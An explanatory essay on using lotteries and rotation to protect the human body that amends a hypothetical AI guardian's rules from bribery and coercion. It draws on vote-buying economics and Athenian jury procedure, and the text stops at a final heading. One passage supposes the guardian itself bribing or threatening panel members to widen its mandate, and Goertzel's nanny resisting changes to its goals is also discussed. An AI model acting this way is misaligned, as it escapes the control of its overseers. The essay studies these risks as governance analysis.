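# Random selection and rotation as protection against bribery and coercion of those who amend an AI guardian's rules

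## What is an AI guardian's amendment body, and who would want to bribe or threaten it?

An AI guardian is a hypothetical AI system with lasting power to enforce a set of rules on everyone, such as a ban on building dangerous technology. Its amendment body is the group of people authorized to change those rules. Anyone who controlled that group could use the guardian's power for private ends without tampering with the AI itself, so it matters how its members are chosen. One old method is to choose members by lottery and replace them often. Athens chose its jurors by lot, and Venice used several lotteries in electing its head of state, the Doge.

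No AI guardian exists. The idea comes from a small number of essays and philosophical papers, whose writers disagree about whether anyone could or should build one.

### The idea of a lasting guardian

The AI researcher Goertzel (2011) gave an early and detailed sketch of such a guardian in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* He imagined a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a very large number of robots. It would hold back dangerous technology while humanity worked out what it wanted from far more powerful AI. The nanny would be strongly inhibited from modifying its own goals and would have a mandate to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel admitted was somewhat arbitrary. His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allowed for a nanny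 that would hold back far more powerful AI forever. Goertzel thought a nanny would be much easier to build than a self-improving AI that keeps its good intentions. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that a safe nanny would require solving most of the same problems.

Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that stays almost invisible in daily life and only enforces certain background conditions. An AI guardian would be close to the last of these.

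In a later paper on the "vulnerable world", Bostrom (2019) explains why anyone might want such a power. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that would devastate civilisation unless the world were far better organised than it is, such as a way to make nuclear weapons from glass, metal and batteries. General protection against black balls would take extremely effective policing inside states and strong governance above them. An AI guardian would be one way to get both, though Bostrom does not put an AI in charge of either. In his illustration of total surveillance, algorithms flag suspicious behaviour and human officers decide how to respond, and he declines to judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

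Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of research on how advanced AI could fix the course of history, describes a way to make the arrangement last. The builders write a constitution, make its enforcement the AI's goal, and give the AI the power to enforce it. They store copies of the AI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in several places, so that no one can easily destroy them all. From time to time they reload the original version to check that newer ones have not drifted. According to Forethought, a constitution enforced this way could operate indefinitely.

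*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives the most exact definition, with five conditions for what it calls bounded superintelligent authority. First, the AI substantially exceeds every human institution across many fields that matter to government. Second, a constitution confines it to a specified domain, such as checking compliance with a treaty. Third, national and local institutions keep every power they have not explicitly delegated. Fourth, human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the AI's role. Fifth, the arrangement needs periodic reauthorisation.

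Rost proposes no implementation and does not claim that one is feasible or desirable. The paper tests the concept against six requirements for governing institutions, drawn from political theory and AI safety research, and finds structural failures on four: legitimacy, freedom from domination, limits on scope, and resilience when things go wrong. It finds these failures even though it assumes that the AI at least tries to fulfil its mandate. Without that assumption, Rost regards the governance question as moot. Bribery would be pointless too, because the AI would ignore the amendment.

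### Why someone must be able to change the rules

A guardian with unchangeable rules would leave nobody to bribe, but it would also preserve every mistake its designers made. Goertzel considered the objection that people could not repair a machine that had the wrong goals and resisted changes to them. He proposed adding a goal that the machine stay open to suggestions from thoughtful humans that it may be misinterpreting its other goals, though he conceded that it might misinterpret this goal too.

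Even good rules go out of date. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit AI training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The parties could modify these thresholds after the treaty took effect because, Scher and colleagues write, nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and better algorithms keep raising what a given amount of computation can produce. *Living constitutions* (2026) argues more generally that a constitution for a national AI model must be able to change or it will end up misaligned with the people it serves, but that changing it without structure, traceability or accountability makes it unstable.

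The treaty gives an Executive Council the authority to make changes, with the United States and China as its initial members. Scher and colleagues want few parties on the council so that the agreement can be adapted more quickly. The treaty relies on inspectors and intelligence agencies instead of an AI enforcer, and its drafters say the political will for it does not yet exist. It is still a useful example of an amendment body, and it shows a drawback of requiring only a few people to agree to a change, which is that an attacker has fewer people to corrupt.

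### Why attackers would turn to the people

Suppose an AI guardian has copies in many places, an original that can be used to expose any drift, and the ability to detect and stop interference. An attacker who wants different rules would then have to get them through the lawful amendment process. A guardian that follows valid amendments would enforce a bought amendment as faithfully as an honest one, because the text of an amendment does not show why the members voted for it. The attacker could therefore try to bribe members who have debts or threaten them at their homes.

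This reasoning assumes that the machine itself is well defended. If its software has a flaw, or if an attacker can forge the record of a vote, the members may not be the easiest target.

The AI nanny in Goertzel's sketch would have a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance, which might block an amendment that was obtained by bribery and that most people hated. But the guardian would then have to predict public opinion and overrule its own amendment body based on that prediction, which moves authority from people to the machine. The inhibition also wouldn't stop a dull technical amendment about which most people have no opinion, so a clever attacker would choose that kind.

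### Bribery, coercion and the lottery

Bribery means offering a member a benefit, such as money or a job for a relative, in return for a vote. Coercion means threatening a member with harm to obtain a vote. A bribe works only if the member is willing to sell a vote, and every offer risks a report to the police. A threat can also work on an honest member, and if that member gives in, the attacker may have spent almost nothing. The body is captured when an outside interest uses bribery, coercion or both to control enough votes to decide the outcome.

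Sortition means choosing people for a public task by lottery. The pool is everyone whose name can be drawn, and the panel is the people drawn for one decision or one term. The pool could be every adult on earth or a few thousand engineers, and an attacker would face very different problems in each case.

Rotation means replacing office-holders after a fixed, usually short, term. Offices can rotate without a lottery, as presidencies with term limits do, and a judge drawn by lot could serve for life. Rost gives a strict example of rotation from the Roman republic, where a dictator appointed in an emergency held full authority for at most six months and was charged with preserving the constitutional order, not changing it. Rome thus separated the power to act from the power to amend, much as an AI guardian with a separate amendment body would.

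### Who would attack, and what they would want

States have the greatest means to bribe or threaten members of the amendment body, and perhaps the strongest motive. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. With a lead that short, a brief exemption from a worldwide ban could decide which country ended up ahead, so a government might offer large bribes or make serious threats to get one.

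Firms can have an equally concrete stake in an amendment. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which were already on the market when Scher and colleagues wrote, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would forbid new models of that size. An amendment raising the limit to 10²⁵ would allow them again. A company that already had the chips and staff could estimate how much that amendment was worth to it.

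Criminal groups would probably care more about surveillance than computation, and would want to narrow what the guardian may watch. Bostrom notes in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" that many states already struggle to subdue organised crime. Such groups also have long experience of making threats.

Factions, the religious or political movements that want the rules to embody their own creed, have an advantage over others who might bribe or threaten the panel, because a member who already shares the creed needs no bribe. Bostrom says that a pernicious ideology or a special interest group could capture a world government.

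The guardian itself might also use people to bribe or threaten members of the amendment body, in order to widen its own mandate. Rost assumes that the AI tries to fulfil its mandate, and so sets this possibility aside. But Rost also describes how the mandate could widen without corruption, as legislatures see how well the AI performs and keep delegating more to it, each time by a proper vote. Choosing members by lottery would not prevent this.

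Some attackers want to pass a change and others want to block one, and this affects how many members they must bribe or threaten. Suppose a panel of 100 needs a supermajority, a required share of votes larger than one half. If the share is two thirds, a change needs 67 votes, so 34 members can block it. If it is nine tenths, a change needs 90 votes, so 11 members can block it. If the vote must be unanimous, one member can block it. Raising the required share makes a change harder to force through but easier to block, which helps a firm that profits from a loophole, since it only has to block the change that would close it.

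Much then depends on what happens when no proposal passes, as Rost's condition of periodic reauthorisation illustrates. If the guardian's authority lapses unless two thirds vote to renew it, an attacker with 34 votes can switch the guardian off. If its authority continues until two thirds vote to end it, the attacker can keep the guardian in power after it has gone wrong.

### Three moments of attack

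Before the draw, the attacker does not know who will sit on the panel. They could corrupt a large part of the pool, pack it with sympathisers, or tamper with the lottery. A cheaper method is to let it be known that any panel member who votes as the attacker wants will be rewarded. The attacker then pays only those members and does not need to know their names beforehand.

Between the draw and the vote, an attacker can target particular members. Exposure time runs from when an attacker can first learn who the members are to when they vote. An adaptive attacker waits for the names before choosing whom to corrupt, and so wastes no effort on people who were never drawn. The exposure time before a given vote can be years on a permanent council with a public membership, but may be only hours on a panel that meets and votes within a day.

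Most corrupt bargains depend on what happens after the vote, because a careful briber pays only once the member has voted as agreed, and a threat means little unless the attacker can carry it out. In both cases, the attacker must find out how the member voted. Members who have left office may have lost any protection that came with it, and frequent rotation produces many more former members. Harming one of them also warns the next panel.

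### Why one captured vote can matter more here

When a bribed parliament passes a bad law, the next parliament can usually repeal it. If a whole state goes bad, outside forces still act on it. Bostrom lists these in his singleton essay: competitors overtake the state, other states intervene, people emigrate, ideas arrive from abroad, and better-run societies serve as a model for reformers. A singleton that went bad would face none of these forces.

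The more specific danger is an amendment that changes the rules for making amendments. Cardano, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together), allows this, since its users can vote to change the conditions for approving a rule change. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a specification of the system, names "capture via iterative rule changes" as a risk. For an AI guardian, the sequence might begin with a technical-looking amendment that lowers the required share of votes from two thirds to a simple majority. On a panel of 100, the attacker needs 67 votes for that amendment but only 51 for each later one. The next amendment could shrink the pool to people the attacker can control, and a last one could abolish further amendments. The guardian would then enforce the result against everyone, including any later majority that wants to undo it.

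The obvious defence is to make the rules about amendment harder to change than the rest. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) treats this as a design question of which rules belong at which level and how hard each level should be to change. The Cardano specification leaves open whether such a barrier creates useful stability or harmful rigidity. Judging by the numbers above, it can probably do both. If changing the amendment rule takes 90 votes of 100, an attacker will find it very expensive to rewrite, but 11 members can also block a repair if the rule proves faulty.

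Some consequences would also outlast a repeal. If a captured panel raised the limit on training for a single month, a prepared firm or state could finish a forbidden model in that month, and restoring the old limit would not remove the copies. Blocking an amendment usually does less lasting harm, because it can be proposed again at the next session, unless it was meant to close a gap that someone was already using.

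## How does choosing members by lot change the cost of buying a decision?

Suppose the amendment body is a permanent board of nine publicly known members that decides by simple majority. An attacker wants a change that all nine oppose, and each member would want $100,000 to vote for it. Buying the five votes needed at that price would cost $500,000. Economists who study the buying of committees have found ways to pay much less, so the value of a lottery depends partly on whether it also blocks those cheaper methods.

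### Buying a known board of nine

The cheapest method of buying a decision comes from Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2004). In his example, three neighbours own a green space together, and a developer wants to buy it on terms that would hurt all three. She offers each of them a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation if that vote turns out to be decisive. If two neighbours vote the same way, the third can't change the outcome, so he may as well take the penny. If they split, his vote decides, and the compensation covers his loss. All three therefore vote yes, so no single vote is decisive and the developer owes three pennies.

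On the board of nine, the same offer produces a 9–0 vote, and the attacker pays nine token sums. A single official who disliked the change as much would have cost $100,000, so the board is cheaper to buy than one person. The offer works on a committee of any size, under any voting rule short of unanimity. Under unanimity, every yes vote is decisive, so the attacker must compensate every member.

Dal Bó's result depends on several assumptions. The attacker can see how each member voted and can make each payment depend on all the votes. Members dislike the outcome the attacker wants, but the act of voting for it does not bother them. They can talk to one another but cannot sign binding contracts. They believe that the attacker would pay the large sums if the vote were close. No rival makes a counter-offer.

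He then drops the main assumptions one at a time. If the ballot is secret, the attacker can pay only according to the result, and the price returns to five full compensations, or $500,000. The price is the same if the attacker can see the votes but can offer only a flat payment for a yes. If members could contract to fine anyone who votes yes, they could raise the price as high as they liked, but they would need money and a way to collect the fines. Members who have just been chosen by lot are unlikely to have either.

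Panels are best assessed by assuming that members also dislike casting a corrupt vote, because of conscience or fear of being found out. Suppose each member would need $10,000 to overcome this reluctance. The attacker must now pay nine members a total of $90,000, but still doesn't have to compensate them for the harm the change does. Bribing a board of 501 would cost about $5 million. The total bribe therefore rises with the number of members because each must be paid to overcome this reluctance, while their concern about the outcome may add nothing to it.

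Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1994), in *Trivial Bribes and the Corruption Ban*, show how bribes can be cheap even without such elaborate offers. They wanted to explain why legislators sell favours for so little. In 1892, for instance, Chicago aldermen took between $100 and $25,000 for privileges worth far more. In their model, one briber faces identical legislators who decide without talking to each other. If the bill passes, voters punish all the legislators equally, however they voted. If it fails, only those who voted yes suffer.

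In Rasmusen and Ramseyer's example, five legislators each lose 10 if a bill passes and 5 if they vote yes on a bill that fails. A bill worth 14 to the briber fails if everyone expects it to fail, because persuading a majority of three to risk losing 5 each would cost 15. If everyone expects it to pass, each legislator will vote yes for almost nothing, because voting no would not prevent the loss of 10. A bill worth 80 always passes, also for almost nothing, because everyone knows the briber could afford the 15. Rasmusen and Ramseyer conclude that larger legislatures will tend to receive smaller bribes, because larger groups find it harder to coordinate.

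In this model, members who assure each other that they will vote no can defeat the bill worth 14, so a panel that meets and deliberates has a defence that isolated voters lack. Talking does not help against the developer's offer in the green-space example, because each neighbour does better by voting yes whatever the others have promised.

Both models arguably make the attacker's task too easy. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) makes it harder by ruling out payments that depend on other people's votes and assuming that members settle on whichever pattern of voting gives the proposal the least chance of passing. Each member's dislike of the proposal is private and lies between zero and a known maximum. The attacker announces the bribes publicly and wants to be certain of winning.

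The attacker should bribe more members than the vote requires, because each extra bribed member makes everyone else's vote less likely to be decisive, and so lowers the bribe they will accept. If each member's dislike of the amendment, measured in dollars, is equally likely to be anything up to some maximum, the cheapest plan is to bribe everyone. The total cost is then the maximum dislike, times the number of votes needed, times the probability that exactly that many members vote yes when each does so with probability (votes needed ÷ members). If the maximum is $100,000, a board of nine costs about $130,000 to bribe, or $14,500 a member. A board of 501 has 56 times as many members but costs only about seven times as much, roughly $890,000, or $1,800 a member.

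The public announcement is essential. An earlier draft, *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff 2019), shows that secret offers cost the full price for every vote needed, or $500,000 for the board of nine, because a member who receives one has to suspect that the attacker has bribed only the minimum number, which would make that member's vote decisive. This is some comfort, since bribery is a crime and most bribers hide it. But the draft also describes the union leader Jimmy Hoffa, whose middlemen approached as many jurors as they could in a 1962 case that ended without a conviction. One juror settled for a promise that Hoffa would support his promotion, and Hoffa went on making offers even after another juror had reported him. He may have wanted the jurors to believe that he had already bought the jury.

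The price changes again when a rival buyer competes for the votes. Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, assume that two buyers want opposite results and make their offers in turn, and that the loser always gets a last chance to break up the winner's majority. Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, explain that members in this model care about how they themselves vote, and that a buyer pays only for votes delivered.

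Suppose an attacker wants to bribe a nine-member panel to pass a change, and a rival would spend up to $1 million to stop it. The members have no preference of their own. If the attacker buys five members, the rival needs to win back only one, so each of the five must receive $1 million and the total is $5 million. If the attacker buys all nine, the rival must win back five, so $200,000 each is enough and the total is $1.8 million. With 501 members the total is about $2 million, hardly more than for nine. The price depends mainly on the rival's budget, and if the rival refuses to bribe anyone, this protection disappears.

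Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, found an error in Groseclose and Snyder's condition for when the smallest possible majority is cheapest to buy. Groseclose and Snyder (2000) accepted the correction but kept their general claim that bare majorities should be rare. Fehrler and Schneider tested the model in a laboratory, with people playing the two buyers. The buyers bought more votes than they needed and mostly responded to changes in the stakes as the model predicts, but the number and size of their bribes did not match its exact figures. Because the legislators' behaviour was programmed, the experiment shows how buyers behave but not whether real members would sell their votes.

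All of these prices assume that the attacker knows whom to pay.

### Adding the lottery

A panel of nine, drawn by lottery from a pool of 100,000 people, could replace the board. If the attacker can corrupt people only before the draw, buying five of them is no longer much use, because the chance that even one gets a seat is about one in 2,200. The attacker has to corrupt a share of the whole pool and hope that the draw picks enough of those people.

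The chance of success follows from the binomial formula. Let p be the corrupt share of the pool, n the size of the panel and k the number of votes needed. The probability that the panel contains at least k corrupt members is

P = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up over every j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. For a panel of nine from a pool that is 40 percent corrupt, the terms for five, six, seven, eight and nine corrupt members are 16.7, 7.4, 2.1, 0.4 and 0.03 percent. They add up to about 27 percent. For a panel of 501 the same sum is about three in a million.

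| Corrupt share of the pool | Panel of 9 | Panel of 101 | Panel of 501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.9% | 0.001% | practically zero |
| 40% | 26.7% | 2.1% | 0.0003% |
| 45% | 37.9% | 15.6% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 62.1% | 84.4% | 98.8% |
| 60% | 73.3% | 97.9% | 99.9997% |

A large panel resembles its pool more closely than a small one, which protects the guardian while most of the pool is honest and harms it once most of the pool is corrupt. If 60 percent of the pool is corrupt, a panel of nine still has about one chance in four of an honest majority, while a panel of 501 has almost none. Using a large panel is therefore a reason to guard the pool, including the rules about who may enter it. The table gives the chance of a corrupt majority in one draw, but the risk grows over repeated draws, so an attacker who keeps 40 percent of the pool corrupt for years could expect to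 capture a panel of nine eventually.

The binomial formula treats each seat as a separate draw from an unchanging pool, which is close enough when the pool is much larger than the panel. For a smaller pool, the hypergeometric formula is exact because it accounts for nobody being drawn twice. If K of the N people in the pool are corrupt, the chance that a panel of n has exactly j corrupt members is C(K, j) × C(N − K, n − j) ÷ C(N, n). For example, a pool of 600 that is 40 percent corrupt contains 240 corrupt people, so a panel of 501 can never have the 251 needed for a majority, though the binomial formula gives that outcome a nonzero chance.

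For an even chance of capturing a panel drawn from 100,000 people, the attacker must corrupt 50,000 of them. The risk of exposure may be a bigger obstacle than the money. The attacker could save most of the bribes by promising to pay only those the lottery picks, but would still have to approach all 50,000 people, and any of them could report the offer to the police. If one person in a thousand reports an offer, an attacker who approaches five members of a known board has a 0.5 percent chance of exposure, while one who approaches 50,000 people should expect about 50 reports.

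Some members of the pool may already support the change, though. If a fifth of them belong to a movement that wants it, the attacker has to bribe only another 30 percent of the pool to reach half.

The table also assumes that every honest member votes against the attacker, which will often be wrong. Suppose 40 percent of the pool is corrupt and one in five of the honest people favours the change. Then 52 percent of the pool will vote yes, and a panel of 501 passes the change about 81 percent of the time, compared with three times in a million if all the honest people opposed it. If honest opinion is evenly divided, corrupting a tenth of the pool raises the yes vote to 55 percent and the chance of passage to 98.8 percent. A large panel therefore gives strong protection against a change that nearly all honest people reject, but much weaker protection when they are divided.

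### When the attacker can wait for the names

An adaptive attacker waits for the names before choosing whom to corrupt, so the size of the pool doesn't affect the cost. Once the names of a panel of 501 are public, buying it costs as much as buying a permanent board with the same members and voting rule, whether the lottery drew from a thousand people or eight billion. The economists' discounts also apply again. The lottery protects the panel only while its members are unknown or out of the attacker's reach.

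The exposure time starts as soon as an attacker can learn the names, which may be before anyone announces them. If a clerk sees the list a week early and can be bribed, the exposure time is a week longer than the official calendar shows.

In that time the attacker has to find the members, approach them, convince them that the money is real and arrange a way to check their votes. Suppose 60 percent of the members would sell their votes if the attacker reached them. On a board that sits for years the attacker can reach all of them, so the corrupt share is 60 percent, and the table gives a 73 percent chance of capturing a board of nine and near certainty for a board of 501. If a panel instead votes so soon after the draw that the attacker reaches only half its members, the corrupt share falls to 30 percent. The chance of capture then drops to about 10 percent for a panel of nine and practically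 zero for one of 501.

This calculation assumes that the attacker reaches each member independently, which favours the defence. But the attacker may reach nearly everyone by obtaining the whole list early, or nobody without it. In that case the security of the list matters more than the number of members. A small pool also helps the attacker prepare. A government could study the debts and families of 3,000 eligible engineers long before any draw, so that it needs much less time afterwards.

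Shortening the exposure time does not stop an attacker who publicly promises to reward the next panel, whoever its members turn out to be. A secret ballot does not stop the attacker either if the promise covers every member and depends only on whether the change passes. Such a promise is expensive, since the attacker must offer each member enough to outweigh the harm from the change and then pay the whole panel. It is also conspicuous. Dal Bó makes a similar point about general elections, where a buyer would probably have to advertise the bribes in the mass media to reach so many voters. Officials who saw such an advertisement could postpone or annul the vote.

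Panel members need time to understand what they are voting on, and they have little if they vote within hours of being drawn. They could instead study for weeks while their names are kept secret or they are kept out of contact with outsiders. If the secrecy or isolation holds, this shortens their exposure to bribery without shortening deliberation, but members could still be threatened after the vote.

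### Requiring two thirds

A supermajority rule raises the price of buying a change and lowers the price of blocking one. Under a two-thirds rule, a briber needs six votes on a panel of nine to pass a change and four to block it. On a panel of 501, the briber needs 334 votes to pass it and 168 to block it.

If 40 percent of the pool is corrupt, as before, a two-thirds rule lowers the chance that an attacker can force a change through a panel of nine from 27 percent to about 10 percent, but raises the chance that the attacker can block one from 27 percent to about 52 percent. On a panel of 501, forcing a change through becomes practically impossible, but the attacker can block one in about 99.9 percent of draws, compared with three in a million under simple majority. This is because blocking now takes just over a third of the panel instead of half, and the corrupt share of a large panel is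 usually close to that of the pool.

Requiring more votes also makes a known panel more expensive to bribe into passing a change and less expensive to bribe into blocking one. Under Louis-Sidois and Musolff's assumptions, with members' dislike of the change spread evenly from zero to $100,000, bribing a board of nine to pass it costs about $130,000 if five votes are needed and $164,000 if six are. If members would dislike losing a change just as much, the cost of blocking it falls from $130,000 to about $104,000. Passing a change costs about $312,000 if eight votes are needed. Under unanimity it costs $900,000, because every member then knows that their vote is decisive.

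Dal Bó shows that if a share f of a committee's members will never take a bribe, requiring a majority of 1 − f is enough to end nearly free capture, so unanimity isn't needed. Suppose two of nine members are incorruptible and oppose the change. If seven votes are required, the attacker needs all seven of the others, so each is decisive and must receive full compensation. A designer would have to guess f in advance, and with a lottery f would vary from one panel to the next.

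Dal Bó also considers a committee that can vote in secret to require unanimity, and then votes on the proposal. If all nine members must agree to require unanimity, the attacker can get the proposal through by fully compensating one of them, for $100,000. If any single member can require it, the attacker has to compensate all nine, for $900,000. An amendment body whose members each had that power would be very hard to bribe into making a change. But as he points out, any member who disliked a proposal could then require unanimity and vote no, so an attacker who just wanted to keep the existing rules would need to bribe only one person.

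## How did Athens use lotteries to protect its courts and its laws?

In the later fourth century BC, Athens drew its jurors by lot on the day of the trial and assigned each case to a courtroom only after the jurors had gone in, so a litigant could not know in advance whom to bribe. The Athenians developed this procedure over several decades, perhaps partly because a general had reportedly bribed a jury to acquit him. They also began giving the final vote on permanent laws to people known as nomothetai, or lawmakers. Historians long believed that the nomothetai were also chosen by lot, which would make them the closest ancient counterpart to a randomly selected amendment body, but some now think that no such lottery took place.

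Athens had no professional judges. Juries of several hundred citizens listened to speeches from both sides and voted without discussing the case among themselves. Each year the city enrolled and swore in 6,000 citizens over thirty as jurors. Lotteries were a normal part of Athenian government. Canevaro (2011), in *The Twilight of Nomothesia*, estimates that Athens had around 30,000 male citizens and about 1,200 yearly officials, 1,100 of them chosen by lot.

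### From yearly courts to a draw on the day

In the fifth century, Athens seems to have assigned each juror to one court for a whole year. Historians infer this from comedies and court speeches, because no full description of the early system survives. A litigant who knew which court usually heard his kind of case could work out months ahead who would judge him. Bribing just over 250 of these men would guarantee a win before a jury of 500.

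In 409 BC the general Anytus stood trial for losing Pylos, an Athenian fort on enemy territory, and the jury acquitted him. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians* (27.5), an account of the city's government by Aristotle or one of his students, he had bribed the jurors and was the first to show others how. The writer mentions this in one sentence, some eighty years after the trial, while reporting complaints that pay for jury service had lowered the quality of the courts. He doesn't say how many jurors Anytus bribed or how anyone found out.

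By about 392 BC the playwright Aristophanes could joke about citizens waiting to hear which court their letter would send them to. Each letter marked a section of the juror pool, and the city apparently now drew lots on the day to assign sections to courts. A briber could no longer tell in advance who would hear his case. But the men of a section still sat together, so he could bribe most of one section and hope it was assigned to his case. Drawing jurors individually removed this opportunity. Hansen (1985), in *Athenian Nomothesia*, notes that between about 370 and 350 BC jurors entered a daily draw with bronze tickets, stamped differently from those used to choose officials.

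No ancient writer explains why the city made these changes. The connection with Anytus is a modern inference from the order of events, although the reasons that the *Constitution of the Athenians* gives for individual steps make it plausible.

### At the entrances to the courts

Chapters 63 to 69 of the *Constitution* describe the procedure in the 320s BC. Each juror owned a ticket, by then a small boxwood plaque, with his name, his father's name, his home district and one of ten letters. The letters divided each of the city's ten tribes into ten roughly equal sections. On a court day, the men who wanted to serve went to their tribe's entrance and dropped their tickets into ten boxes, one for each letter. Attendance was voluntary, so even that day's pool was uncertain until the men had gathered.

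An attendant shook the boxes and an official drew one ticket from each. The ten men whose tickets he drew had to fix the remaining tickets into the allotment machines. The writer explains that the city picked these men by lot so that the same person would not always do this job and cheat.

An allotment machine was an upright slab with five columns of slots, and each tribe had two machines, so that each letter had its own column. Archaeologists have found stone examples, mostly later than the text, with a channel down the side for a tube. The official poured black and white cubes into the tube and released them one at a time. Each cube decided whether the five men whose tickets were in one row would serve (white) or go home (black). If 300 men of a tribe came and the courts needed 200, each machine would hold 150 tickets in 30 rows, and the official would use 20 white cubes and 10 black ones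 for each. Until the cubes came out, an attacker couldn't know which of the 300 would be jurors that day.

A briber also couldn't know where the jurors would sit. Each man chosen by the machine drew an acorn-shaped token from a jar, and the letter on it stood for one of the courts. He held it up for the presiding official, who dropped his ticket into the box for that court. The writer says this was done so that each man would go to the court he had drawn, not the one he wanted, and nobody could fill a court with people of his choosing. An attendant then gave the juror a staff in the colour painted over the entrance of his court. If a man who had sold his vote tried to enter a different court to hear the case, the colour of his staff would show that he didn't belong there. His ticket had also gone to the court he had drawn, so he had to go there to get it back and collect his pay.

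With the jurors in their places, the officials held another lottery to match magistrates to courts. They used two machines, one with cubes in the colours of the courts and the other with cubes bearing the magistrates' names. Because each magistrate brought his own cases, the litigants did not know until then which jury they would face, and the jurors did not know which case they would hear. If four courts were sitting, even an attacker who had the full list of jurors for one court would have had only a one in four chance that it would hear his case.

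A last draw inside each courtroom picked one juror to run the water clock that timed the speeches and four others to look after the ballots. The writer gives a similar reason for this draw, that nobody should be able to reach these men in advance and arrange a fraud.

Jurors voted in secret. Each received two bronze discs with a short rod through the middle. The disc with a hollow rod was a vote for the prosecutor, and the disc with a solid rod was a vote for the defendant. The juror covered the ends of the rods with his fingers, dropped the disc he wanted to count into a bronze jar, and put the other into a wooden one. A briber therefore couldn't check how a juror had voted, which ruled out the nearly free bribes in Dal Bó's model.

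Trials ended within the day, so jurors were exposed to bribery and coercion for only a few hours, which they spent together in a guarded room. The draw could also make bribery more expensive. In Plato's version of his speech at his trial, Socrates says he would have gone free if thirty votes had changed sides. If the jury had been known in advance, a rich friend could have saved him by bribing thirty jurors who would otherwise have convicted him. If the city had drawn 501 jurors from all 6,000 on the day, only about one man in twelve would have had a seat. The friend would have needed to bribe about 360 such men beforehand to expect thirty of them on the jury, and any of the 360 could have reported him.

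### Did the courts need so many lotteries?

The historian Edwin Carawan has pointed out that the successive lotteries look redundant. Once the machine has picked jurors at random, the acorns seem to add little. And if officials then match cases to courts at random, nobody gains much by packing a court.

A corrupt official might rig one draw, but he would struggle to rig three that different people carried out in public. The city also sometimes combined several juries for one important trial. If that was the only case of the day, assigning it to a court by lot kept nothing secret, so the protection had to come from the earlier draws. These reasons justify some duplication, but they don't show that every step was necessary.

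Victor Bers, in *Just Rituals* (2000), reads much of the procedure as ritual. On that view, the Athenians could have kept a step because it gave the court dignity, even if it never stopped a cheat. A step could also have served both purposes, since a ceremony watched by hundreds of people is harder to rig. But anyone who copies the Athenian system should be careful about assuming that each stage existed because it had defeated an attacker.

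Athens also had a law against bribing juries. A speech preserved among those of the orator Demosthenes quotes the law, which covers people who joined together to bribe a court or the Council, and advocates who took money. Douglas MacDowell, a historian of Athenian law, took the law as a sign that Athenians saw jury bribery as a continuing problem. A speech by another orator, Aeschines, supports this view. In about 345 BC he told a jury that some men had already stood trial for trying to bribe the Assembly and the courts, and that other cases were still going on.

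Athens was by then drawing its jurors individually, so the draw had not ended attempts at bribery, or at least suspicion of them. An attacker could still approach a large part of the pool, or bribe a witness or prosecutor whose name he knew. No one can measure whether bribery became rarer, because the only evidence is one story about Anytus and some later accusations.

### Laws that one meeting could not change

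The Assembly was a mass meeting open to all citizens. Canevaro (2013) explains in *Nomothesia in Classical Athens* that in the fifth century it passed permanent laws and one-off decrees in the same way. It used this power in 411 BC to abolish the democracy, and in 406 BC it condemned the generals who had fought at Arginusae together in a single vote. After restoring the democracy in 403 BC, the Athenians ranked laws above decrees and gave the approval of laws to the nomothetai. The Assembly could still decide foreign policy and pass decrees that concerned individuals or applied for a limited period.

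Hansen reconstructs the procedure from speeches and inscriptions. Any citizen could propose a change to the laws. The Assembly also reviewed all the laws at the start of each year, and a board of officials chosen by lot searched for laws that contradicted one another. The later steps were much the same however the process began.

The proposal went to the Council of Five Hundred, which prepared the Assembly's agenda. Its members were chosen by lot and served for a year. The proposer posted the text in the marketplace, in front of the monument to the heroes the ten tribes were named after. A clerk read it aloud at two or more meetings of the Assembly, where anybody could object. If the Assembly decided to proceed, it ordered a session of nomothetai and elected advocates, usually five, to defend the existing law. The nomothetai heard both sides and voted within a day. Their decision was final,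 although for a year afterwards an opponent could take the proposer to court over a harmful law.

The nomothetai voted by a show of hands. Officials asked who found the old law satisfactory, then who preferred the new one, and judged by eye which group was larger. In Hansen's example, about 250 of 1,000 nomothetai raise their hands for the old law and about 500 for the new. The new law passes, and nobody counts the members who kept their hands down. He suggests that the nomothetai used ballots when the result was unclear, which would explain why a decree of 353 BC called for 1,001 members, an odd number that rules out a tie.

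An attacker could influence this procedure in several ways without approaching any voters. The old law had only five advocates, and everybody knew who they were from the day they were elected. If three of them took money to argue badly, the nomothetai might never hear the best case against the change.

A more subtle method was to control the agenda. In 353 BC the Assembly ordered a session of nomothetai for the next day, supposedly to settle the finances of a festival. According to Demosthenes' speech for the prosecution of the politician Timocrates, nobody proposed anything about the festival. Timocrates instead put through a law on people who owed money to the state, which Demosthenes claimed was meant to help three particular debtors. Timocrates had posted no text and ignored the required delays. This is a prosecutor's account and is probably exaggerated. But if it is roughly right, the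 short notice that would have made the voters hard to bribe also prevented opponents from finding out what the vote would be about. Choosing voters shortly before they vote is safe only if the proposal has been public for much longer.

### Were the nomothetai drawn by lot?

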